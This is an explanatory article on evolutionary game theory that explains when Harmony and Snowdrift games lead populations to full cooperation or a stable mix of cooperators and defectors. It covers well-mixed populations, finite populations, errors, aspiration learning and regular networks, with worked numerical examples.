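# Harmony and Snowdrift Games on Networks: When Everyone Ends Up Cooperating and When a Mixed Population Persists

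## What are the Harmony and Snowdrift games, and where does each lead a population?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members interact, earn something from each interaction, and copy or inherit the behaviour that earns most. In its simplest models, members meet in pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Harmony and Snowdrift games are two of the four classes of these pairwise games. In a Harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so a population that copies success ends up with only cooperators. In a Snowdrift game, each player earns more by doing the opposite of what the other does, so cooperators and defectors persist together in a fixed proportion.

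Both outcomes hold for a population in which everyone meets everyone. Since the early 1990s, biologists, economists and physicists have studied what happens to them when each player interacts with only a few neighbours in a network, and when players use different learning rules.

The approach came from biology, where John Maynard Smith adapted the game theory that economists had built for rational players by treating payoffs as reproductive success instead of utility (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Evolutionary game theory*). Individuals then don't have to reason. The same mathematics applies to people who learn from each other. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists learning, copying, inheritance and even infection among the ways a successful strategy can spread.

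### Payoffs and best replies

Each player earns an amount that depends on its own choice and on the other player's:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | 1 | S |
| a defector earns | T | 0 |

S is the "sucker's payoff" and T is the "temptation" to defect. The other two payoffs can be set to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection without loss of generality. If they are originally R and a smaller amount P, subtracting P from all four payoffs and dividing by R − P turns them into 1 and 0. The subtraction has no effect on the dynamics, which depend only on differences between payoffs, and the division changes only their speed.

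The Snowdrift game is named after a story about two drivers trapped by a blizzard on either side of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car and hope the other does the work. In the version that Hauert (2004) gives in *Cooperation in structured populations*, getting home is worth b and clearing the road costs c, with b larger than c. If both shovel, they split the work and each earns b − c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the shoveller earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither shovels, both remain stuck and earn nothing. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

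Suppose the benefit b of getting home is 4 and the cost c of shovelling is 3. The payoffs are 2.5 for sharing the work, 1 for shovelling alone, 4 for letting the other do it, and 0 if neither shovels. Dividing by 2.5 gives S = 0.4 and T = 1.6. Hauert's general formula is S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, where r = c/(2b − c), which he calls a cost-to-benefit ratio. Here r is 0.6. Many studies vary only r, so one number describes the whole game.

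The Snowdrift game becomes a Harmony game if shovelling together gets the drivers home early and the early arrival is worth enough to them. If it is worth an extra amount e to each, a driver gets b + e − c/2 when both shovel. Once e exceeds c/2 (1.5 in the example), this is more than the b that a driver gets by staying in the car while the other shovels. Shovelling alone is still better than being stuck, so each driver should shovel whatever the other does. In *2×2 games*, Hauert (2003) uses the biological term by-product mutualism for this situation, in which an animal helps others by doing what is best for itself anyway.

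To find the best reply, a player compares 1 with T if the opponent cooperates and S with 0 if the opponent defects. If S and T are the axes of a chart, the lines S = 0 and T = 1 divide the plane into four quadrants, one for each class of game.

| Class | S | T | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | above 0 | below 1 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Snowdrift | above 0 | above 1 | defect | cooperate |
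| Stag Hunt | below 0 | below 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | below 0 | above 1 | defect | defect |

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, trace the differences between the games to two problems. When S is below 0, a cooperator risks doing worse than if both players had defected. When T is above 1, a player is tempted to defect on a partner who cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both problems, the Stag Hunt has only the risk, and Snowdrift has only the temptation. Harmony has neither, so *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, a 2012 paper, includes it only for completeness. Harmony is still worth studying because it borders Snowdrift at T = 1, the point above which the temptation to defect appears.

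Snowdrift goes by other names. Political scientists know it as Chicken and biologists as Hawk–Dove, in which two animals contest a resource worth s. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that costs i, more than the resource is worth. Hauert shows that this is the Snowdrift game with b = (s + i)/2 and c = s. Putting those values into the formula for r gives s/i, the value of the prize relative to the cost of the injury. (His page prints 2s/(s + i), which is c/b and belongs to a different scaling.)

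### From payoffs to a law of motion

Take a very large population in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. Biologists call it well mixed. Physicists call the calculation that follows a mean-field analysis, because each player in effect faces the population average. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 1, and otherwise earns S, so its average payoff is x + (1 − x)S. A defector earns T with probability x and otherwise nothing, which averages xT. The difference is the payoff advantage of cooperators:

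g(x) = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S

Plotted against x, this is a straight line. Its height is S at x = 0, the advantage of a lone cooperator over the defectors around it, and 1 − T at x = 1, the advantage of cooperators over a lone defector. The long-run outcome depends only on whether each of these values is positive or negative.

To get from payoffs to change over time, suppose that the number of cooperators grows, per head, at a rate equal to the gap between a cooperator's payoff and the average payoff in the population. That gap works out as (1 − x)g(x). Multiplying it by x, the share that is doing the growing, gives the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

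dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)

Imitation leads a population to the same outcome. Each player occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and copies that player's strategy if its payoff was higher, with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and these meetings shift players towards the strategy with the higher payoff in proportion to g(x). Hofbauer and Sigmund show that this rule reproduces the replicator equation exactly, apart from a constant that sets the speed.

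The population stops changing where one of the three factors is zero. At x = 0 and x = 1 there is nobody left with the other strategy to copy, so imitation can never leave those states; they are absorbing. The third possibility is g(x) = 0, which gives

x_e = S/(S + T − 1)

provided that this number lies between 0 and 1.

In a Harmony game the line g(x) is above zero at both ends, and therefore everywhere, so cooperators always earn more. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the odds of meeting a cooperator, x/(1 − x), grows at exactly the rate g(x). Because g(x) never falls below the smaller of S and 1 − T, which are both positive, the odds grow without limit and x goes to 1 from any start that includes some cooperators. If T = 0.5 and S = 0.5, for example, then g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 for every x, and the odds multiply by e, about 2.7, every two units of time. A population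 that starts with 1% cooperators reaches 50% after about 9 units and 99% after about 18.

In a Snowdrift game, the line's left end lies above zero and its right end below. Cooperators earn more when they are rare, because defectors mostly meet other defectors and get nothing, while a cooperator who meets a defector still gets S. When cooperators are common, defectors earn more by exploiting them. The line crosses zero once, at x_e, and the population moves towards this point from either side. For the two drivers above, with T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, g(x) = 0.4 − x. With 10% cooperators, their advantage is 0.3 and their share rises; with 90%, it is −0.5 and their share falls. The population settles at 40% cooperators. Near this point, small disturbances fade at the rate S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1), here 0.24, which halves them in about three units of time.

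Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, use the same Snowdrift game but divide all payoffs by b, so mutual cooperation no longer has a payoff of 1. The equilibrium share of cooperators is then (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ/2), where ρ = c/b. For the two drivers, ρ is 0.75 and the share is again 0.4, as expected if the choice of scale makes no difference.

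At x = 0.4 a cooperator earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and a defector earns the same, 0.4 × 1.6, while every driver would earn 1 if all of them shovelled. Full cooperation still cannot last, because the first defector among cooperators earns 1.6. In general, the average payoff at x_e is ST/(S + T − 1), and with T above 1 this is less than 1 exactly when S is. The mixed population therefore earns less than a fully cooperative one throughout the part of the Snowdrift quadrant where S is below 1, and more where S is above 1. On the map of the S–T plane in Hauert's (2002) *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, the quadrant contains Chicken for S below 1 and Leader and Battle of the Sexes above it. The population dynamics are the same in all three games, and most simulations stay below S = 1.

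The game changes from Harmony to Snowdrift as T rises above 1, but in this model the final share of cooperators falls from 100% without a jump. With S fixed at 0.4, the population ends in full cooperation for T up to 1. It ends with 95% cooperators at T = 1.02, 80% at T = 1.1, and 40% at T = 1.6.

The remaining two classes are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the whole line lies below zero, and defectors take over from any mixed start. In a Stag Hunt the line rises from below zero to above it, so x_e is a tipping point. A population that starts above x_e ends in full cooperation, and one that starts below it ends in full defection. A system is bistable when, as here, it has two stable outcomes and the starting state determines which one it reaches. On some networks, and under some kinds of social influence, the two stable outcomes can be full cooperation and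 a mixture.

The results so far rest on four assumptions, which Roca and colleagues set out in their 2009 review: the population is infinitely large, its members meet at random or each plays against all the others, nobody changes strategy by mutation or mistake, and strategies spread in proportion to payoff differences. With two strategies, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, the replicator equation then allows only the outcomes already described: one strategy takes over, the two coexist at a stable proportion, or the initial proportions determine which one takes over. The only exception is the trivial game in which both strategies always earn the same.

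### One player who randomises, or many who differ

A 40% cooperation rate can arise in different ways. In a mixed population, which biologists call a polymorphism, 40% of the players always cooperate and the others never do. Alternatively, every player can use the same mixed strategy, cooperating with a probability of 40% in each encounter.

Game theory first treated the mixture as random choice by individual players. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of a Snowdrift game, both players randomise, each cooperating with the probability p that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns p + (1 − p)S and defecting earns pT. The two are equal when g(p) = 0, so p = x_e. Roca and colleagues give a Hawk–Dove example in which two doves earn 3 each, a dove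 facing a hawk earns 1, a hawk facing a dove earns 5, and two hawks earn 0. The equilibrium strategy is to play dove one time in three. Maynard Smith interpreted the same number as the fraction of animals in a population that always play dove.

Under random meeting, a player's expected payoff depends on the rest of the population only through how often partners cooperate, so it is the same whether 40% of players always cooperate or all players cooperate 40% of the time. The equilibrium x_e therefore applies to both cases. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, considers a population where everyone cooperates with probability p and a rare newcomer cooperates with probability q. The newcomer earns (q − p)g(p) more than the residents. If p is below x_e, g(p) is positive and newcomers who cooperate slightly more can invade. If p is above x_e, those who cooperate slightly less can. In the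 long run, the population's probability of cooperating moves to x_e.

The argument also applies when players cooperate with different probabilities. Under the replicator equation, the average probability of cooperating, m, changes at a rate equal to the variance of the individual probabilities times g(m). In a population of pure cooperators and pure defectors, that variance is x(1 − x), which gives the ordinary replicator equation. The variance affects only the speed of change, while the sign of g(m) determines its direction. Once the average reaches x_e, every probability earns the same, so selection favours no particular make-up of the population. Theory may therefore predict the 40% without predicting how each player behaves. Orzack, Hines and Gomulkiewicz (2005) made this point about evolutionary models such as Hawk–Dove, some of which predict only the mixture shown by the population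 as a whole. A uniform population of randomisers fits those models as well as a blend of fixed types.

A mixed strategy can be read as the average play of a population whose members each use a pure strategy and meet at random, as Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011) summarize it in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*. This reading is as old as the equilibrium concept and appears in John Nash's 1950 Princeton thesis. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, quote the line on page 21 where he takes up what he calls the "mass action interpretation". Nash published it nowhere else, and biologists later arrived at the idea independently.

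The equivalence between a population of pure cooperators and defectors and one whose players randomize depends on players meeting at random. A player with four fixed neighbours does not face the population average, so it matters a good deal whether those four always cooperate or choose at random. In the usual network models, each player holds one pure strategy at a time, and a "mixed population" is one that contains both cooperators and defectors.

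### Networks and update rules

On a network, players have a fixed set of partners instead of meeting at random. Players are nodes, links join those who play each other, and a player's total payoff is normally the sum of its payoffs across its links. A player's degree, k, is its number of links. The well-mixed population corresponds to a complete network, in which every player is linked to every other. Clustering also matters. It is the chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, so that the three form a triangle.

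Most of the work uses a few types of network. A lattice is a regular grid, often a square one on which each player's neighbours are either the four nearest players or all eight squares that a chess king could reach. The grid with four neighbours contains no triangles, so its clustering is zero, while the grid with eight contains many. Simulations usually join opposite edges so that no player sits at a border. A random network links players by chance. In the version that Roca and colleagues compare with lattices, every player still has exactly k neighbours, which separates the effect of having few partners from the effect of having partners who are linked to each other. A small-world network is a lattice with a few links rewired at random, which shortens the paths between distant players but leaves most of the triangles in place. In a scale-free network, most players have a few links and a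 small number of hubs have a great many.

Setting two of the payoffs to 1 and 0 also loses generality when players have different numbers of links. If all players have the same number of links, adding a constant to every payoff does not change the differences between neighbours' total payoffs. But a hub receives the constant once per link, so it gains more than players with fewer links. Two games that are equivalent on a lattice can therefore behave differently on a scale-free network.

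The other component is the update rule, which determines how a player revises its strategy. W denotes a player's total payoff. Five rules recur in the literature.

Under the replicator rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and compares their payoffs, W. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies its strategy with probability (W of the neighbour − W of the player)/Φ; otherwise the player keeps its own. Dividing by Φ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Roca and colleagues set Φ to the larger of the two players' degrees times [max(1, T) − min(0, S)], which in a Snowdrift game equals T times that degree.

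The Fermi rule, whose formula comes from statistical physics, also starts with a random neighbour. The player copies that neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where β is the selection strength and the payoff difference is again the neighbour's payoff minus the player's. At β = 0 the probability is always 1/2. At large β the player almost always copies a neighbour who did better and almost never one who did worse. At values in between, players sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse.

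Unconditional imitation is deterministic: a player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. In death–birth updating, an individual dies and strategies from its neighbourhood compete for the empty place, each with a probability of taking it proportional to payoff. Roca and colleagues also let the player's old strategy compete, while other versions leave it out.

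Under best response, a player looks at its neighbours' current strategies and switches, with some fixed probability, to whichever strategy would earn it more against them. Unlike the other update rules, this involves no copying, so a player can bring back a strategy that has vanished from the population. A population of all cooperators is therefore no longer absorbing in a Snowdrift game.

One decision shows how far apart the rules are. Take T = 1.6 and S = 0.4 on a square lattice with four neighbours. A defector has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. It earns 1.6, and so does each of the three defectors. The cooperating neighbour has three cooperators around it besides the defector, and earns 3.4. The chance that the defector turns cooperator at its next update depends on the rule:

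| Update rule | Chance of turning cooperator | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | 7% | picks the cooperator 1 time in 4, then copies with probability 1.8/6.4 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 21% | picks the cooperator 1 time in 4, then copies with probability 0.86 |
| Death–birth updating | 35% | 3.4 out of a total payoff of 9.8 |
| Unconditional imitation | 100% | the cooperator earned most |
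| Best response | 100%, if it revises | cooperating would earn 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 |

In a complete network these differences mostly disappear. Under the replicator, Fermi and death–birth rules, the strategy that currently earns more always spreads, so the sign of g(x), the average payoff difference per encounter, sets the direction of change. The Fermi rule gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)tanh(βg(x)/2), which is zero at the same points as the replicator equation and positive in the same places. A Harmony population therefore still goes to 1 and a Snowdrift population to x_e, only at a different speed. Hofbauer and Sigmund find that best response differs from the replicator dynamics only in details. The Snowdrift population heads straight for x_e, reaches it in finite time and stays there. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) also notes that most dynamics behave alike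 in the mean-field limit.

Unconditional imitation can be an exception. If everyone in a complete network revises at the same moment, they all copy the strategy of the same top earner. A Snowdrift population then goes to full cooperation in one step if its level of cooperation is below x_e, and to full defection if it is above. If players revise one at a time, the population moves to x_e and stays near it, as usual.

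The choice of rule matters much more on a sparse network, because each player responds to the share of cooperators among its own neighbours, and that share varies from player to player.

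## When do small numbers, errors or other ways of learning overturn these outcomes?

Even when everyone meets everyone, the replicator equation's other assumptions can fail, and the effects differ between Harmony and Snowdrift games.

### Chance in a finite population

The standard model of a finite population is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. It has N players, n of them cooperators. In each step, everyone plays everyone else, and one player reproduces with a probability proportional to its payoff. The offspring has the parent's strategy and replaces a player picked at random. N steps make one generation. The model can also describe social learning, in which the replaced player instead copies the reproducing player's strategy.

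The number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. The odds that it falls rather than rises equal the average payoff of a defector divided by that of a cooperator. Because this is a ratio, subtracting the same amount from all payoffs can now change the odds. The examples below mostly give mutual defection a payoff of 0.01 instead of 0.

The two uniform states, n = 0 and n = N, are absorbing here too. From any other state there is some chance, however small, of an unbroken run of steps to one of them, so the population reaches one given enough time. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* shows by calculation that pairwise imitation in a finite population ends the same way.

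Chance changes little in a Harmony population, because the population was already heading for an absorbing state. But if there are very few cooperators, they may disappear before they spread. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, by Antal and Scheuring, gives the probability that a lone cooperator takes over a large population as 1 − P/S, where P is the payoff of mutual defection. With S = 0.25 and P = 0.01, the probability is 96%. The time to take over grows as N ln N steps, or about ln N generations.

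In a finite population, the mixture in a Snowdrift game cannot last forever. Roca and colleagues study a game with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, S = 0.2, T = 1.8 and 0.01 for mutual defection. The replicator equation predicts 19% cooperators. A finite population fluctuates around that share, but from almost any start it eventually ends in full defection. The time this takes grows exponentially with the population size N. Below the predicted share, cooperators earn more than defectors, which pushes their number back up. Cooperation therefore disappears only after many unlikely steps, and a larger population needs more of them. A state that lasts very long but not forever is called metastable. Network simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps also record such states.

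According to Antal and Scheuring's formulas, each additional player multiplies the mixture's lifetime by about 1.13 for these payoffs, leaving aside factors that grow more slowly. Adding ten players makes the mixture last 3.4 times as long, and going from 100 players to 1,000 makes it last about 10^48 times as long. In all but small populations, the mixture is permanent for practical purposes.

A Snowdrift game close to the boundary with Harmony protects a mixed population only weakly. The time until one strategy takes over grows with population size N as N ln N in a Harmony game, as N^(3/2) when T is exactly 1, and exponentially in a Snowdrift game. If T is just above 1, the exponential growth appears only at large N. Antal and Scheuring computed an example in which mutual cooperation earns slightly less than defecting against a cooperator. Small populations in this example became uniform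 even faster than if both strategies had earned the same.

When T = 1.02 and S = 0.4, the replicator equation predicts 95% cooperators. By the same formulas, the mixed population's lifetime grows by a factor of only 2.7 for every 2,100 or so additional players. A population of 100 has about five defectors at equilibrium, and chance soon removes them, leaving full cooperation even though this is a Snowdrift game.

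Selection strength also matters, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) gives an example with 30 players and a game in which the two strategies coexist. Without selection, a lone mutant that takes over needs 870 steps on average. As selection gets stronger, this average time switches between rising and falling twice, then rises without limit.

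### When players reproduce after only a few games

In the process described so far, everyone plays everyone before anyone reproduces. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez instead let s randomly chosen pairs play one game each. One player then reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff from these games, its offspring replaces a random player, and all payoffs reset to zero. When s is very large, this recovers the usual process.

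The extreme case is s = 1, where reproduction follows every single game. Only the two players who have just met have earned anything, so one of them must be the parent. With a share x of cooperators in a large population, there are three possibilities:

- Two cooperators meet, with probability x². A cooperator reproduces, however much or little they earned.
- Two defectors meet, with probability (1 − x)². A defector reproduces, even though the pair earned next to nothing.
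- A cooperator meets a defector, with probability 2x(1 − x). The cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T).

The parent is therefore a cooperator with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)S/(S + T). The player who makes way is a cooperator with probability x. The difference is the expected change in the number of cooperators per step:

x(1 − x)(S − T)/(S + T)

This has the form of the replicator equation, with a constant in place of g(x). The payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection no longer appear, and the outcome depends on which of S and T is larger. If T is larger, defectors take over.

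In a Snowdrift game with S below 1, T is always above S, so the mixture of cooperators and defectors gives way to full defection. More surprisingly, full cooperation also gives way to full defection in every Harmony game with T above S. These make up half of the Harmony games with S between 0 and 1. Defectors win because selection compares the two players of a mixed pair with each other, and the defector earns more in that pair.

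One Harmony example has payoffs R = 1, S = 0.25, T = 0.75 and P = 0.01. With s = 1, the chance of ending in full cooperation is about (2/3)^m when m players defect at the start. That is two in three with one defector and below 2% with ten, whether the population has 100 members or 1,000. When everyone plays everyone else, the same game ends in full cooperation from nearly every starting mix of players.

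We can find how many games it takes to recover that result by following a rare defector in a population of cooperators. Before each reproduction, it plays 2s/N games on average. When it plays, it earns T out of a total payoff of S + T + 2(s − 1), since the other s − 1 games are between cooperators who earn 1 each. It is replaced with probability 1/N per step, so over its lifetime it leaves 2sT/(S + T + 2s − 2) offspring on average. Defectors spread if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

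| Games before each reproduction (s) | Games per player per generation | Offspring of a rare defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.79 |
| very many | very many | 0.75 |

This agrees with the exact calculations of Roca and colleagues, in which the outcome switches at s = 2 or 3 and matches the usual one by s = 10. The switch happens at the same s for every population size they tried. Here s is the number of games played before each reproduction. A generation has N reproductions, so at s = 10 each player plays about 20 games per generation.

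In general, rare defectors die out when 2s − 1 is larger than (1 − S)/(1 − T). The right-hand side grows without limit as T approaches 1, so a Harmony game near the Snowdrift boundary needs many more games for defectors to die out. In *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez give a second example, with payoffs of 11, 2, 10 and 1, in which defectors die out only when s is above 5. They add that with suitable payoffs, defectors can prevail even when s is as large as the population.

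Roca and colleagues tested whether the result is an artefact of only two players being able to reproduce, which makes the population in effect tiny. They gave every player some payoff from outside the game, so that those who had not played could reproduce too. An outside payoff of a tenth of the game's total made hardly any difference. When the two were equal, the effect was smaller but still clear. At ten times the game's payoff, reproduction was almost random, but the slight remaining bias was in the same direction.

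The mixed population in the previous part's Snowdrift game breaks down as s falls. With 100 players and s = 100, the population stays near 19% cooperators for a very long time. At s = 10 the long-lived share of cooperators is lower, and at s = 5 Roca and colleagues found that the population drifted to full defection without a long-lived mixture. At s = 1 the mixture's lifetime grows only in proportion to N.

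This matters less for animals, which usually have many encounters per generation and so have a large s. For people who change their behaviour after one or two encounters, s is small, and the replicator equation may give wrong predictions even if they do imitate success.

### Random changes of strategy

Genes mutate, and people make mistakes or try something new. Suppose that players switch to the other strategy at random at a rate μ. Cooperators then lose μx and gain μ(1 − x), a net change of μ(1 − 2x). Adding this to the replicator equation, as in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022), gives

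dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x) + μ(1 − 2x)

At x = 1 the right-hand side is −μ, so full cooperation is no longer a resting state. Let y be the small share of defectors in a Harmony population. New ones appear at a rate of about μ, and imitation removes them at a rate of about (1 − T)y. The two balance at

y ≈ μ/(1 − T)

With μ = 0.01 and T = 0.5, 2% of the population defect at any time. How errors occur matters little here. In *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) assume that errors happen at birth, so strategies with more offspring also produce more mutants. With the same μ and T, and S = 0.5, their equation also gives 2%.

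The approximation breaks down near T = 1, where imitation hardly punishes a lone defector. Solving the full equation with S = 0.4 and μ = 0.01 gives the following shares of cooperators:

| T | No errors | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 86% |
| 1.1 | 80% | 75% |
| 1.6 | 40% | 41% |

With errors, the share of cooperators declines smoothly across the boundary from Harmony to Snowdrift games. The work of Chen and colleagues implies the same for any error probability below one half. Both games then have exactly one equilibrium at which both strategies are present, so their outcomes differ only in the share of cooperators.

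The realistic size of μ depends on what it represents. Genetic mutation rates are tiny, but for people, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, think it reasonable to consider rates above 10%, because players in experiments often explore their options instead of imitating. In the equation above, μ = 0.1 with T = S = 0.5 leaves 16% defectors, so an observer who saw only that share would not guess that cooperating is always the better choice. Some human players do defect in Harmony games, for reasons that may go beyond error.

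Errors also matter in a finite population, where they help the Snowdrift mixture persist. If the last cooperator disappears, sooner or later someone cooperates by mistake. With S = 0.2 and a payoff of 0.01 for mutual defection, Antal and Scheuring's formula gives this lone cooperator a 95% chance of spreading, which returns the population to its mixture. The population is uniform most of the time only if errors are rarer than chance extinctions. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives the required error rate as of the order of e^(−N)/√N, which is about 10^(−45) for 100 players. The mixture is therefore the normal state in a population of any size that makes occasional errors.

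### Players who look only at their own payoff

Imitation requires players to know what others earn. Players can learn without this information by keeping their strategy when they are satisfied with their payoff and trying the other when they are not. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) analyses this rule in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone. Each player compares its average payoff with the same fixed aspiration level, m.

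Their Harmony run used T = S = 0.5, a game that imitation takes to full cooperation. Under the aspiration rule, the outcome depends on m. A cooperator earns 0.5 + 0.5x on average and a defector earns 0.5x. When players apply the rule without mistakes, the outcomes follow from these two payoffs:

| Aspiration m | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | stays where it started |
| between 0 and 0.5 | rises to 2m and stops; stays put if it started higher |
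| between 0.5 and 0.75 | 100% from every start |
| between 0.75 and 1 | 100% if it started above 2m − 1, otherwise 50% |
| above 1 | 50% |

Suppose players are satisfied when they earn at least m = 0.2, and 10% of them start as cooperators. Defectors earn only 0.05, so some of them switch. As cooperators become more common, the remaining defectors earn more, and at 40% cooperators they earn exactly 0.2. Everyone is then satisfied and nobody changes any more. Cooperators earn 0.7 at this point, but defectors don't compare their payoffs with those of cooperators, so they don't switch. Under imitation, this difference in payoffs would lead defectors to switch until everyone cooperated.

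Consensus also fails when the aspiration level m is above 1, because even full cooperation leaves everyone dissatisfied, so all players keep switching and the population splits evenly. In an intermediate range of m, only cooperators can be satisfied. Full cooperation is stable there, and the population can reach it without any initial cooperators because dissatisfied defectors try cooperating on their own. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues find that full cooperation attracts nearby states only if m is above T and below the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 1. T is above 1 in a Snowdrift game, so no aspiration level meets this condition.

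Their Snowdrift run used T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, for which imitation leads to 50% cooperators. With low aspirations, the population can again stop at almost any level of cooperation. At m = 0.5, for instance, a population that starts with 10% cooperators stops at 33%, while one that starts with 90% stays at 90%. With high aspirations, most starting levels lead to 50%. This matches the imitation result only by coincidence, because players who are all dissatisfied divide evenly whatever the payoffs. In the game of the two drivers, they would still divide evenly, while imitators would settle at 40% cooperators.

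The model also allows for noise, by giving satisfied players a small chance of switching and dissatisfied ones a small chance of staying. With any noise, full cooperation is no longer an exact resting state, just as with random errors. In the Harmony run at m = 0.75 and a noise level of 0.1, however, a satisfied cooperator surrounded by cooperators switches only about once in 22,000 opportunities, and cooperation remains almost complete. Strong noise pushes every game towards 50% cooperation. Weak noise makes the states in which everyone was satisfied metastable. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the population still looked frozen after 200 units of time, which Aguilar-Janita and colleagues compare to the length of a typical experiment, but it had changed in much longer runs.

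Even when players meet at random, a Harmony game leads to full cooperation only if there are cooperators to copy and players compare payoffs with each other, play enough games between updates, and seldom switch strategies at random. As T approaches 1, the number of games required and the share of defectors that errors leave behind both rise steeply, so the Harmony games closest to the Snowdrift boundary are the first to lose full cooperation.

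## When does a regular network turn a Snowdrift game into one that ends in full cooperation?

On a sparse network, players meet only their own neighbours, so g(x), the payoff advantage in a well-mixed population, no longer settles which strategy spreads. In one well-understood case, though, a single added constant corrects it. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, studied a very large random network in which every player has k neighbours and payoffs influence copying only slightly. They found that, apart from a constant that sets the speed, the share of cooperators follows

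dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(x) + Δ]

The number Δ depends on the game, the update rule and k, but not on x. The same equation describes a well-mixed population that plays a different game:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | 1 | S + Δ |
| a defector earns | T − Δ | 0 |

On a plot of cooperators' payoff advantage against x, the network shifts the whole straight line up or down by Δ. The left end moves from S to S + Δ, and the right end from 1 − T to 1 − T + Δ. In a Snowdrift game the right end starts below zero. If Δ is larger than T − 1, the right end rises above zero, so cooperators have the advantage at every x and the population ends in full cooperation, as in a Harmony game.

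### How copying makes neighbours alike

Mean-field analysis tracks only x. Pair approximation, the method behind Δ, also tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy. Let q_C be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours, and q_D the share of cooperators among a defector's neighbours. In a well-mixed population, both equal x.

Suppose payoffs have no influence and players copy random neighbours. A player who has just copied a cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied. The strategies of its other k − 1 neighbours are related to the player's old strategy. Pair approximation assumes that once we know this old strategy, the copied neighbour's strategy gives no further information about the other neighbours' strategies.

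The player in the middle was a neighbour of a cooperator, so it used to be a cooperator with probability q_C and a defector otherwise. The new cooperator therefore has on average

1 + (k − 1)[q_C × q_C + (1 − q_C) × q_D]

cooperating neighbours. The local shares stop changing when this equals kq_C, the average for all cooperators. Links between cooperators and defectors must also come to the same number whichever side we count from, so x(1 − q_C) = (1 − x)q_D. Solving the two equations gives

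q_C = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

q_D = x − x/(k − 1)

With four neighbours and 40% cooperators, 60% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, against 27% of a defector's.

Under weak selection, the local shares settle much faster than the overall share x changes. Every act of copying changes the local shares, but random copying turns as many cooperators into defectors as the reverse on average, so x tends to shift only through the slight influence of payoffs. Ohtsuki and Nowak could therefore hold x fixed while the local shares settled, then use the settled values to work out the slow change in x.

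### Where Δ comes from

Under the Fermi rule with a small selection strength β, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call pairwise comparison, the number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator compares itself with a defecting neighbour or the other way round, so only the payoffs of two such neighbours matter.

One of the cooperator's neighbours is the defector. Among the other k − 1, the formula for q_C gives 1 + (k − 2)x cooperators on average. That is the same as having one neighbour who is certain to cooperate and k − 2 who match the population average. The defector's other neighbours include (k − 2)x cooperators, the same as one certain defector and k − 2 average neighbours. Each of the two players thus has one neighbour of its own kind, one of the other kind, and k − 2 average ones:

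| | own kind | other kind | k − 2 average neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cooperator earns | 1 | S | (k − 2)[x + (1 − x)S] |
| the defector earns | 0 | T | (k − 2)xT |

The cooperator's lead is (1 + S − T) + (k − 2)g(x). Dividing by k − 2 leaves g(x) plus a constant:

Δ = (1 + S − T)/(k − 2)

A cooperator gains 1 from a neighbouring cooperator, but it also competes with the defector that earns T from it. In the game of the two drivers, with T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, the second effect is larger. With four neighbours, Δ is −0.2/2 = −0.1, so the network slightly favours defectors. The formula requires at least three neighbours. As the number of neighbours k grows, Δ shrinks to zero and the equation approaches the ordinary replicator equation.

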